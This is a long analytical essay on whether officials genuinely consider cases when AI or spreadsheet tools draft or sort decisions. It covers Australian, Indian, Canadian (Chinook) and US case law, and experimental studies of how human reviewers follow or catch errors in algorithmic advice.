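The test in these Australian rulings is easy to apply to AI-written summaries, although none of the rulings concerned one. If the software leaves out an essential fact, such as a medical report that answers the main objection to a claim, an official who reads only the summary has not considered that fact. It should not matter that the official could not have noticed the omission, since the minister's ignorance was no defence when a civil servant left something out.

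It is less certain that officials may rely on a language model's summaries as freely as on those from their staff. The High Court allowed reliance on staff summaries partly because of the "collective knowledge, experience and expertise" of the civil servants who advise a minister, and a language model is not a civil servant. An agency could answer that the software is only a tool its staff use, like a search engine, and that a summary's accuracy matters more than who wrote it. That answer is more convincing if staff have checked the summary against the file, or at least tested the tool on similar files. Otherwise the agency has little reason to believe that the summary meets the High Court's standard.

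The risk is greater at scale. A tired civil servant might omit a medical report from one summary, but software that handles such reports badly could omit them from thousands, leaving every decision based on those summaries open to the same challenge. Applicants could discover the omission only by obtaining the summary and comparing it with what they submitted.

If a tool ends every summary by advising the official to consult the attachments, the official must consider each time whether to open them. An official who approves a hundred summaries in an hour would struggle to show that they had considered this for each one.

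*McQueen* also concerned a substantial summary of one person's case, with draft reasons specific to that person, so it gives little support to an official who approves a list of cases after reading only the rows.

### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court of Australia considered whether a letter from the tax office contained a decision. An officer had produced the letter by typing details into a template for bulk letters. In it, the tax office told Mr Pintarich that he could settle his account by paying about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He paid, but the tax office later said that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

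Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter was only an outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, because machines now do work that once required a human mind.

The majority's reasoning discourages agencies from presenting unconsidered output as a decision, but it can hurt the people who receive that output. An agency could disown a favourable letter after someone has relied on it. Someone whose application was refused without consideration could argue that the agency still owes them a decision, or might have nothing to appeal against. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Without such a provision, an agency that signs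 for a list of cases would argue that the signature supplies the missing mental process. An applicant could reply that the official reached a conclusion about the list but not about their case.

### How far the rulings reach

The invented agency's four reviewers each handle 2,500 cases a month, or 125 a day over 20 working days, well above the 85 that the Allahabad court considered humanly impossible. The Indian figures do not set a daily limit for other agencies, because a search assessment can involve boxes of seized documents and years of accounts, while a small grant may depend on three or four facts. But the Allahabad ruling suggests that a court may do this arithmetic, and that the agency should be able to explain why 2.88 minutes is enough for each of its cases.

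The rulings also depend on the wording of particular statutes. Section 153D requires approval for each year, and the Australian powers in most of these cases belonged to the minister personally. A law that only requires "oversight" of a system would give an applicant weaker grounds for challenging a bulk or hurried approval. Courts elsewhere may also start from a different assumption. Canadian courts, for example, presume that an official considered the evidence.

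People wrote almost all the drafts in these cases. In India an assessing officer had already studied each taxpayer before the senior officer signed, and the courts still required the senior officer to think independently. If software writes the draft, the approving official may be the first person to consider the case, which makes an unread approval harder to excuse. But software would probably not make some of the mistakes that exposed the Bombay approvals, such as taxing a company for a year before it existed. A batch of neat, consistent drafts would give a court fewer signs that nobody had read them, even if many were wrong.

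## Courts that presume the official considered the case

Canadian and American courts presume that an official who signed a decision considered the evidence, and the person challenging the decision must prove otherwise. In Canada, lawyers have tested this presumption mainly in cases about Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool. An officer using Chinook may have read an applicant's whole file or only one row of a spreadsheet, and the tool does not record which.

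### How an officer refuses an application in Chinook

IRCC staff built Chinook because the department's main case system, the Global Case Management System (GCMS), loaded slowly in offices with poor internet connections. According to IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for the parliamentary immigration committee, offices piloted the tool in 2018 and the department launched it officially in 2019. Most immigration lawyers learned of it in 2021, through a lawsuit by Abigail Ocran, a Ghanaian woman whose study permit application an officer had refused. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, described the sworn evidence that Andie Daponte, an IRCC director, gave in that case. His evidence and later rulings show how the work proceeds:

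1. Chinook copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from GCMS into a spreadsheet that shows many applicants at once.
2. An assistant can add a short summary of the applicant's finances or travel history.
3. The spreadsheet shows any risk indicators or keywords that apply to the application. Officers propose these, and some are favourable, such as a wedding that calls for quick processing.
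4. The officer reviews the application. The applicant's documents stay in GCMS, where the officer can open them while using Chinook.
5. If the officer decides to refuse, a "notes generator" offers a list of reasons and produces standard wording for those the officer picks. The officer can edit the wording or write something else.
6. The officer transfers the decision, the reasons and any indicators to GCMS, and can complete administrative steps for many cases together. The department has told officers to delete the spreadsheets daily.

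The officer's working notes are deleted with the spreadsheet. Daponte said that the spreadsheets posed a privacy risk and would need heavy redaction before anyone outside the department could see them. He also said that officers must review everything and make sure they agree with an assistant's summary. When officers open Chinook, they see a warning, quoted by Meurrens, that the tool "does not replace reviewing documents". But Chinook does not track whether an officer has opened the documents in GCMS.

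### The department's account and the missing minutes

IRCC maintains that an officer decides every application, and that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and does not make reviews less thorough. It acknowledges that Chinook displays notes from separate analytics tools, for example that an applicant is a minor or has another application open.

In its May 2022 briefing to the committee, *CIMM* (2022), IRCC said that officers review "all client-submitted information". The February 2024 version, *CIMM* (2024), omits the word "all". The edit may be trivial, but reading everything an applicant sent is a different job from reading some of it. In the 2024 briefing, IRCC also promised an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook, with an expected completion date of autumn 2023, which had already passed.

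A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made offices 18% to 30% more efficient. The department attributes this to less waiting for screens and "shorter review time per application". If all the time saved was loading time, officers could be reading as carefully as before. The briefings do not separate loading time from reading time, so the study does not show whether officers read less carefully.

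Reliable figures on minutes per file are hard to find. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application, which would be less than the invented agency's 2.88 minutes. But the article does not reproduce the figures, and Moayyed represents applicants who challenge refusals.

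Critics also cite refusal rates. According to documents in the Ocran case, officers refused 34% of study permit applications in 2018, the year Chinook was introduced, 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. The increase is consistent with Chinook making refusals easier. But the rate had been rising slowly since 2016, the pandemic disrupted 2020, and the mix of applicants may have changed as their numbers grew. On a government lawyer's advice, Daponte did not answer when Ms Ocran's lawyer asked whether Chinook had caused the increase.

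### Attacking the tool, then attacking the reasons

Under the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 *Vavilov* ruling, the Federal Court reviews a visa refusal by asking whether the officer's decision was reasonable, which means that the reasons must justify the result in light of the law and the evidence. The court does not decide the application afresh, so an applicant who wins usually gets a new decision from a different officer rather than a visa.

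The department chose Ms Ocran's case to test whether the record it gives the court was complete without the Chinook spreadsheets. The court dismissed her challenge in February 2022 without ruling on that point.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued before the Federal Court that an artificial intelligence (AI) tool had produced the refusal. He said no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. The judge answered that an officer had made the decision, so the use of AI was irrelevant. The judge added that a court should examine whether the decision was reasonable, and that doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

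The judge accepted that AI had assembled material for the officer, although the department says that Chinook contains no AI. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's description. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about the tool. It also leaves open the hardest case, in which an officer clicks through a prepared refusal. That officer has "made" the decision only if Canada's Directive is read as treating a signature as enough.

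Two months later, in *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a 67-year-old restaurant owner made a similar argument to the Federal Court. He claimed that Chinook could generate notes on many applications in "a fraction of the time" an ordinary review would take. The judge dismissed the case because Mr Raja had no evidence linking the tool to any unfairness in his own application. The officer had wrongly written that he was not listed as a director of his company, but the judge considered this a minor error because the documents still did not show how much of the company he owned. Indian courts have treated some more glaring mistakes as signs that nobody read the draft.

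Within about two weeks, two other applicants won by focusing on the officers' reasons. The Federal Court's *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) concerned an engineer who wanted to take a business degree. The officer's notes were mostly stock sentences that appeared to Justice Sébastien Grammond to come from Chinook. He accepted stock sentences as long as the officer had considered the facts. But this officer had doubted the study plan partly because Mr Safarian's earlier degree was in another field and his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. The judge found this "devoid of logic", since people often take a business degree after training and working in another field.

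The applicant in the Federal Court's *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) had left engineering for tourism and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer used three stock sentences to dismiss a hotel management course as a step down academically, redundant and too expensive. Justice Grammond concluded that the officer "simply did not consider the facts", and seemed to have picked a few and ticked the matching boxes. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that if a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

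### Mehrara and the deleted spreadsheets

In the Federal Court case *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the applicants' lawyers challenged both the tool and the officer's reasons. Fatemah Mehrara had studied chemical engineering and run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a management degree in Canada and then start another business. The officer refused her and her son because the officer doubted that they would go home.

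Her lawyers, who included Moayyed, asked the court to stop presuming that officers had considered all the evidence in cases processed with Chinook. They also argued that the tool had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning it had kept the officer from judging the case freely. In support, they filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, a lawyer who researches the department's software, and calculated how little time the officer could have spent on the case.

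Justice Michael Battista kept the presumption because, without it, officials would have to list and analyse every piece of evidence in every decision. He also thought that applicants could rebut the presumption without seeing the officer's entire file, because the presence or absence of an analysis in the reasons is enough to show whether the officer considered the evidence. If the reasons do not deal with important evidence that contradicts the result, a court can infer that the officer failed to consider it.

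He rejected the time estimate because it rested on "untested assumptions" and the government disputed it. Estimates of this kind are open to a sound objection, since an average doesn't determine the time spent on any one file. A reviewer at the invented agency has 7,200 minutes a month for 2,500 cases. If 2,000 of those cases are simple and take one minute each, 5,200 minutes remain, or more than ten for each of the other 500. An applicant who divides hours by cases cannot know which group their file was in. The reviewer's employer is far better placed to find out, so it is hard on applicants to reject their estimate without asking the government for a better one.

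Ms Mehrara still won, because the officer's reasons were flawed. The officer could not see a "logical progression" in her studies and career, although her study plan explained it in detail. The officer also thought that bringing her son would weaken her ties to Iran, without explaining why her husband's staying behind would not strengthen them. The judge set both refusals aside and sent the applications to a different officer.

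The lawyers also objected that the department had deleted the spreadsheet. They had not asked the court to order the government to produce it, as applicants normally would with missing documents, because there was nothing left to produce. Justice Battista decided the point anyway. He compared working notes to reminders that the final reasons replace, and held that an officer's passing thoughts are "only marginally relevant" to whether those reasons are sound. Apart from the notes, the spreadsheet contained only information also in GCMS. The file had no risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

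However, he added that systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", and that the missing material might matter in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. Some indicators come from a tool that searches new applications for patterns found in past cases of fraud or other trouble. If an indicator was biased, it might not appear in the reasons. Unlike the original documents, a saved spreadsheet would also show what the officer had on screen, including any summary by an assistant.

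Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* connects the ruling to deliberative secrecy, the rule that courts do not look into an official's internal deliberations unless they have some reason to suspect unlawful conduct. It concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn about government software, and suggests that critics turn to access-to-information requests and new legislation.

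### Time stamps and stock sentences

Later rulings mostly follow *Mehrara*. In the Federal Court's *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), a Mexican woman pointed out that the officer's reasons and the note recording the use of Chinook bore the same time stamp. Justice Grammond replied that this did not show how long the officer had spent on her application. He was right about the stamp, since an officer who entered both texts at once could have read the application for an hour or not at all.

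The applicant, who already had two degrees, wanted a diploma in personal fitness training and hoped to open a fitness centre with her father. The judge found her explanation vague, contrasted it with the detailed plan in *Khosravi*, and upheld the refusal. Earlier in 2025, he held in the Federal Court's *Rezvani Gilkolaei v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* that an officer could "respond to boilerplate with boilerplate" when an application was generic.

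This is sensible if the officer read the application and found little in it. But suppose an officer refuses two applications with the same sentence without reading either. The applicant with a detailed plan can show that the sentence does not fit it and will probably win, while the applicant with a thin plan will probably lose because the sentence happens to fit. The test therefore detects an unread file only when it leads to poor reasons.

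The presumption has limits. In a 2025 case about an applicant established in Kuwait, the government argued that the officer should get the benefit of the presumption. The Federal Court answered that the presumption "cannot save a decision" that lacks justification, and set the refusal aside because the officer had not engaged with the evidence of the applicant's life in Kuwait. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports that in *Bista*, a 2026 case about a Nepalese student, the court also refused to let the government's lawyer fill gaps in the officer's reasoning. The department therefore cannot defend a refusal that lacks adequate reasons by having someone study the file properly after the applicant sues.

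In all these rulings, the courts treat the written reasons as evidence of what the officer considered, but generative AI makes those reasons less reliable. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, quoting a *Toronto Star* report of March 2026, describes the refusal of a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal credited her with "wiring and assembling control circuits". A disclaimer stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that nobody had used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the department reopened her file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

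The mistake was so odd that anyone who compared the refusal with the application would have noticed it. If the software had described her duties correctly and plausibly, a court would have had good reason to presume that the officer had considered her evidence. IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding applications. But a system that drafts specific, well-organised reasons could make it very hard to tell whether an officer had read the file.

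### Sorting applications before an officer sees them

IRCC used machine learning to develop its triage system, which is separate from Chinook. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in February 2026, explains that models analyze decisions on past applications and that staff use the results to design automated sorting. Fixed rules then confirm eligibility in routine cases before an officer makes the final decision. The department estimates that this automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

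According to the law firm BCF (2024), one sign of a routine visitor visa case is that the department approved a similar application from the same person within the past ten years. Prehar describes a chart, released under access-to-information law, that sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity. The system appears to approve eligibility for the low group and send the others to officers. Officers make the refusals after "individualized assessments", according to a statement on openparliament.ca.

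Critics reply that a system can influence refusals without recommending them. In *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), the lawyer Karina Juma, who helped found an organisation that monitors AI in immigration, argues that a tool is "basically making a recommendation" if sorting or presentation leads an officer to a different result. Bellissimo (2026), whose firm represented the applicant in *Juarez Lopez*, similarly argues that triage, risk indicators and refusal templates do more than assist officers because they shape what officers see.

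Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 applicants should be refused, and the system correctly approves the eligibility of 6,000 others. The remaining 4,000 files include all 1,500 that officers should refuse, so the share to be refused rises from 15% to 37.5%. Nobody has recommended refusing any of these files, but an officer who refuses more than one in three may start to expect problems in the next one, despite training not to read anything into the lack of an automatic approval.

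The same sorting could help these applicants by giving officers more time for the files that need it. The department could test which effect is stronger by giving officers comparable files with and without triage and comparing the results. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes. There is reason to conduct one, because models that learn from past decisions can reproduce the faults in those decisions. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one factor in low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans.

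Courts are unlikely to find out from individual cases whether the official considered the application. The lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them, and that the records available to them contain no simple note of whether triage played a part. An officer's reasons can be adequate without mentioning triage.

### The Morgan cases

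American law began with a principle that sounds much stricter, that "the one who decides must hear". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote those words in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents claimed that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. The Supreme Court held that this claim, if true, would invalidate his order.

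The Court used "hear" to mean that the person who decides must consider and weigh the evidence. An examiner could still collect the evidence, and assistants could sift and analyse it. The principle would allow an official to rely on a good summary, but not to sign a list of cases without considering any of them.

The case went back to a lower court, where the Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get a general sense of it, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's proposed findings, not because Wallace had read too little. The Court added that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if he gave the hearing that the law required.

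Wallace later issued a new order, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said this questioning should never have taken place. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a judgment. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but the people affected lost the most direct way of finding out whether they had done so.

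American courts also apply a presumption of regularity, under which they assume that officials have properly carried out their duties unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to let vitamin sellers question the new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed complicated regulations less than two weeks after taking office. The sellers argued that he could not have studied the enormous record in that time, but the court required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before it would allow the questioning.

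In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court established an exception. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without formal findings, and the Court held that a judge could require officials to testify if there was no other way to review the decision. If officials made findings at the time, challengers must make a strong showing of bad faith before they can question them. An agency can therefore usually protect its officials from questioning by issuing written reasons with each decision, even if another person or a machine drafted those reasons.

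When a judge does hear testimony, it can reveal a lot about how officials made a decision. In the 2025 case about foreign students' records, an official's testimony at a hearing showed how quickly a division chief had ordered the terminations.

### What the presumptions protect

Both countries' presumptions save officials a lot of work. IRCC had 2.1 million pending applications at the end of 2025, according to Mach. If every refused applicant could make an officer explain how long they spent on the file, officers would spend much of their time in court or writing defensive notes, and other applicants would wait longer. The testimony might also be of little use, because an officer who has decided thousands of similar cases would probably not remember a particular one a year later.

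The presumptions also make decisions more final. An agency, a successful applicant or a business can rely on a decision without worrying that it will be overturned because an official admits under questioning to skimming a document. Officials can discuss doubts with colleagues and write tentative notes without having to defend each one. These are good reasons not to cross-examine officials routinely, but they do not justify deleting working material or failing to record which documents an officer opened. Software could log that information without anyone having to testify.

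Without such records, an applicant can rarely prove that nobody read their file. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants must show how a tool affected their decision, but often cannot get the information they would need. IRCC has sent officers' decision notes with some temporary residence refusals since July 2025 (*CIMM*, 2025). The notes make it easier to spot reasons that ignore the evidence, but applicants cannot learn from them how long the officer spent, what the spreadsheet showed, or whether the officer opened the documents.

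## What experiments show about reviewers

Even an official who considers the file, as Canadian and American courts presume officials do, can miss the system's mistake. Researchers have tested how well people catch such mistakes, mostly with hiring choices, medical images and risk scores rather than visa or benefit files. Some reviewers adopted a system's bias, while others noticed many of its wrong scores. Much of the difference seems to depend on what they could see besides the system's output.

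### Professionals given biased advice

Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people adopt a bias built into a hiring system's advice. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, in four rounds. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and details such as their names signalled their race. Participants chose without advice in the first round, then received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

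A participant who studied every application would have found nothing wrong with the advice, because any three of the four qualified candidates were a defensible choice. The bias appears only when someone compares many choices. An official who reviews cases one at a time can likewise read each file carefully and still miss unfairness that comparing the month's decisions would reveal.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In summer 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had done timed sums, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people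 and chose whom to hire or lend to from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals chose alone, while the others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" one used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

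Participants who chose alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, participants discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Yet the professionals often went against the systems' advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time. The advice had a small effect on each choice, but it reversed the overall preference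 between men and women. An agency therefore cannot assume that a system has little influence just because reviewers often disagree with it.

The participants saw six facts about each applicant and had no file to check them against. The researchers had deliberately limited the systems to the same six facts. The generic system predicted performance somewhat better in the researchers' own tests, so people paid for results had some reason to follow it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unfair advice than about factual mistakes, such as a missing payslip. It resembles list sign-off when the list contains only data the system has already used.

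Reviewers can also make mistakes when they see the original evidence. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

### Following advice selectively

People may also follow advice when it matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (cited by Gaudeul and colleagues) asked participants to judge teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the experiment showed no sign of automation bias.

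In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency, called selective adherence, was about as strong with a human expert's advice as with an algorithm's. In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

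Selective adherence is easy to miss in an agency's statistics. If reviewers overturn 10% of the system's refusals overall, they could be overturning 10% for each of two equally large groups of applicants with equally strong cases, or 15% for one group and 5% for the other.

American courts provide evidence that this happens outside the laboratory. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed research on judges who receive a score for the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, believing its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

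Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, and he would require agencies to justify both a system and its human oversight before using it. His evidence is a strong reason not to treat overrides as a sign of good review, since an override can replace a right answer with a wrong one. But he acknowledges one exception, in which child-welfare staff corrected many of a system's errors.

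### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker who did not want to investigate one needed a supervisor's approval.

A technical fault made some of the tool's scores wrong, partly because database queries returned zeros when they should not have. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. It also compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, using 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

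The workers paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified. But they did not follow the tool automatically. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk.

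The 57% figure is harder to interpret. Workers followed more than half of the mistaken labels, which suggests they didn't catch errors reliably, but they investigated about 45% of all reports, so they would have had good reasons to investigate some of these families whatever the label. The comparison also counts a score as wrong only if the tool miscalculated it, so a correctly calculated score counts as correct even if the underlying model misjudged the family.

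De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers had heard or read the allegation, and could look up the family's history in records that the fault had not affected. They had also learned to decide cases before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions. If experience without the tool mattered, staff who joined later might catch fewer errors.

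### Clerks in Polish job centres

Polish job centres began using a scoring system in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information, and clerks could accept or reject its choice of group. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks rejected it in just under 1 in 100 cases.

The main reason was that clerks had no time to consider the results in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. People in the third group, about 30% of the total, could expect little help in practice.

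Nobody can tell how many errors the clerks missed without knowing how many results were wrong. But with an override rate of 1%, the clerks can have corrected at most 1% of the results by overriding. If 5% of the results were wrong, that is at most a fifth of the errors.

Clerks may also have used their judgment before the computer produced a result, since they conducted the interview and had to match each answer to a fixed option. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options, so a clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different option. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied widely between offices. In many areas the computer's result was effectively the decision, while elsewhere it was only part of a broader assessment.

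Automation bias is only one possible reason for a low override rate. A clerk may know that a result is wrong but leave it alone because changing it is slow or risky. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how frontline staff oversee automated tools. Training clerks to be more sceptical would not help much if their managers punished them for overriding results.

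The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after objections from campaigners, auditors and the human rights commissioner, and a ruling by the Constitutional Court.

### Why people miss rare errors

At the invented agency, 2% of the recommended grants are wrong, so a reviewer reads about 50 grants for each wrong one. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%.

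Missing a larger share of errors when they are rare does not necessarily cause more harm in total, because there are fewer to miss. At those rates, people would miss 35 of 500 targets per 1,000 searches when targets are common, and 3 of 10 when they are rare. An agency that makes its system more accurate should therefore still issue fewer wrong decisions, but its reviewers will find fewer errors per hour and may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

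One reason people miss rare targets is that those who almost never find one become quick to answer that there is none, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Another is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to it.

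Trained professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these are the worst figures from particular studies. Untrained people in laboratories can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in at most 10% of searches.

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. This also made people report more targets that were not there. At a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a reviewer who catches more wrongly approved claims but also refuses more people who are entitled to the money.

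Later researchers have tried other remedies, such as motivating people or adding extra test items, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Agencies can use seeded errors similarly. However, the breast-screening comparison found that inserting test images improved detection no more than having two people screen the images, which is a reason to test both methods before relying on either.

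### From images to case files

These visual search experiments used pictures, not case files. In older studies of vigilance, people watched for brief signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A case file does too, and nothing about it prevents a reviewer from getting into the habit of answering quickly or thinking about something else.

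Case files may be harder to check than bags. A baggage screener has a fair idea of what a weapon looks like, while a reviewer may need to notice that a document is missing, that two dates conflict, or that a rule does not suit an unusual family. The reviewer also sees a recommendation, which Wolfe's participants did not. But an agency can tell reviewers exactly what to compare, such as the income on a payslip with the income in the system, so they rely less on spotting something odd.

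The 30% miss rate is therefore not a prediction of how many errors administrative reviewers would miss. If it applied to the invented agency's grants, reviewers would catch 126 of the 180 wrong ones each month, and the agency would issue the other 54 even though a person had read the file. Wrong refusals are more common, at 12% of all refusals, but still far rarer than the targets in the 50% condition.

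### Explanations and drafted text

In the experiments that Green reviewed, explaining a system's output did not help people make better use of its predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Making a model more transparent could even reduce people's ability to detect and correct its errors, although many agencies hope that explanations will help reviewers find them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but still followed the biased system as readily as the fair one.

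The kind of explanation reviewers receive may matter, so a poor result with one kind does not rule out all others. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) simulated hiring decisions with biased recommendations and gave some participants counterfactual explanations, which describe how an applicant would have to differ to get another result. They found that these explanations affected how far people adopted the system's bias.

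Allegheny County's tool displayed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had also displayed the data behind the score. It is also plausible that workers would have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. A reviewer who is told only that income was the most important factor in the score has no figure to check. A reviewer who sees "income recorded: zero" can compare it with a payslip, but only if they open it.

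None of these experiments tested how officials check text drafted by a language model. Most used scores, grades or ratings from older systems, so the results do not show how often current models make mistakes or how often reviewers catch them. They suggest two reasons for concern about a well-written summary. An omission leaves no suspicious number or visible gap to alert the reviewer. And if the model is usually right, the reviewer will rarely find an error and may stop looking for one.

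### Time pressure and lists

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. The Polish clerks' experience is consistent with this. But slowing participants down did not help in the research by Wolfe's group, perhaps because they could only look at the same image for longer. A reviewer with ten minutes instead of 2.88 has time to open the applicant's documents, but may just spend longer on the summary.

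These studies also do not compare batch approval with per-case review, so they cannot show how many more errors the American official would have caught by opening 735 files instead of approving a spreadsheet of 735 names. An agency could test this fairly easily by giving two similar groups of reviewers the same cases, including some with known errors, and the same total time. One group would work through the files and the other would approve a list. The agency would then count the errors each group caught and the correct decisions each wrongly changed.

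Until someone runs such a test, the indirect evidence supports opening the file whenever it contains relevant facts that the list omits. The Allegheny workers could correct a wrong score because they had other information about the family. An official who sees only the columns the system used is more like the Joint Research Centre's participants. But a list makes cases easier to compare, so a reviewer could notice that the system refuses one group unusually often. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would probably miss this.

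### Why the results differ

The table compares the three studies that measured how often people departed from a system's advice.

| | Allegheny County | Joint Research Centre | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the system's output | The allegation and the family's records | The same six facts the systems could use | An interview with the person |
| Obstacles to disagreeing | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | None | Little time, fear of supervisors, restrictive rules |
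| How often people departed from the advice | 34% of mandatory labels | About 45% when grades differed by two points | Just under 1% of results |
| Evidence that departing helped | Workers rejected mistaken labels more often | Participants earned no more than those without AI | Unknown |

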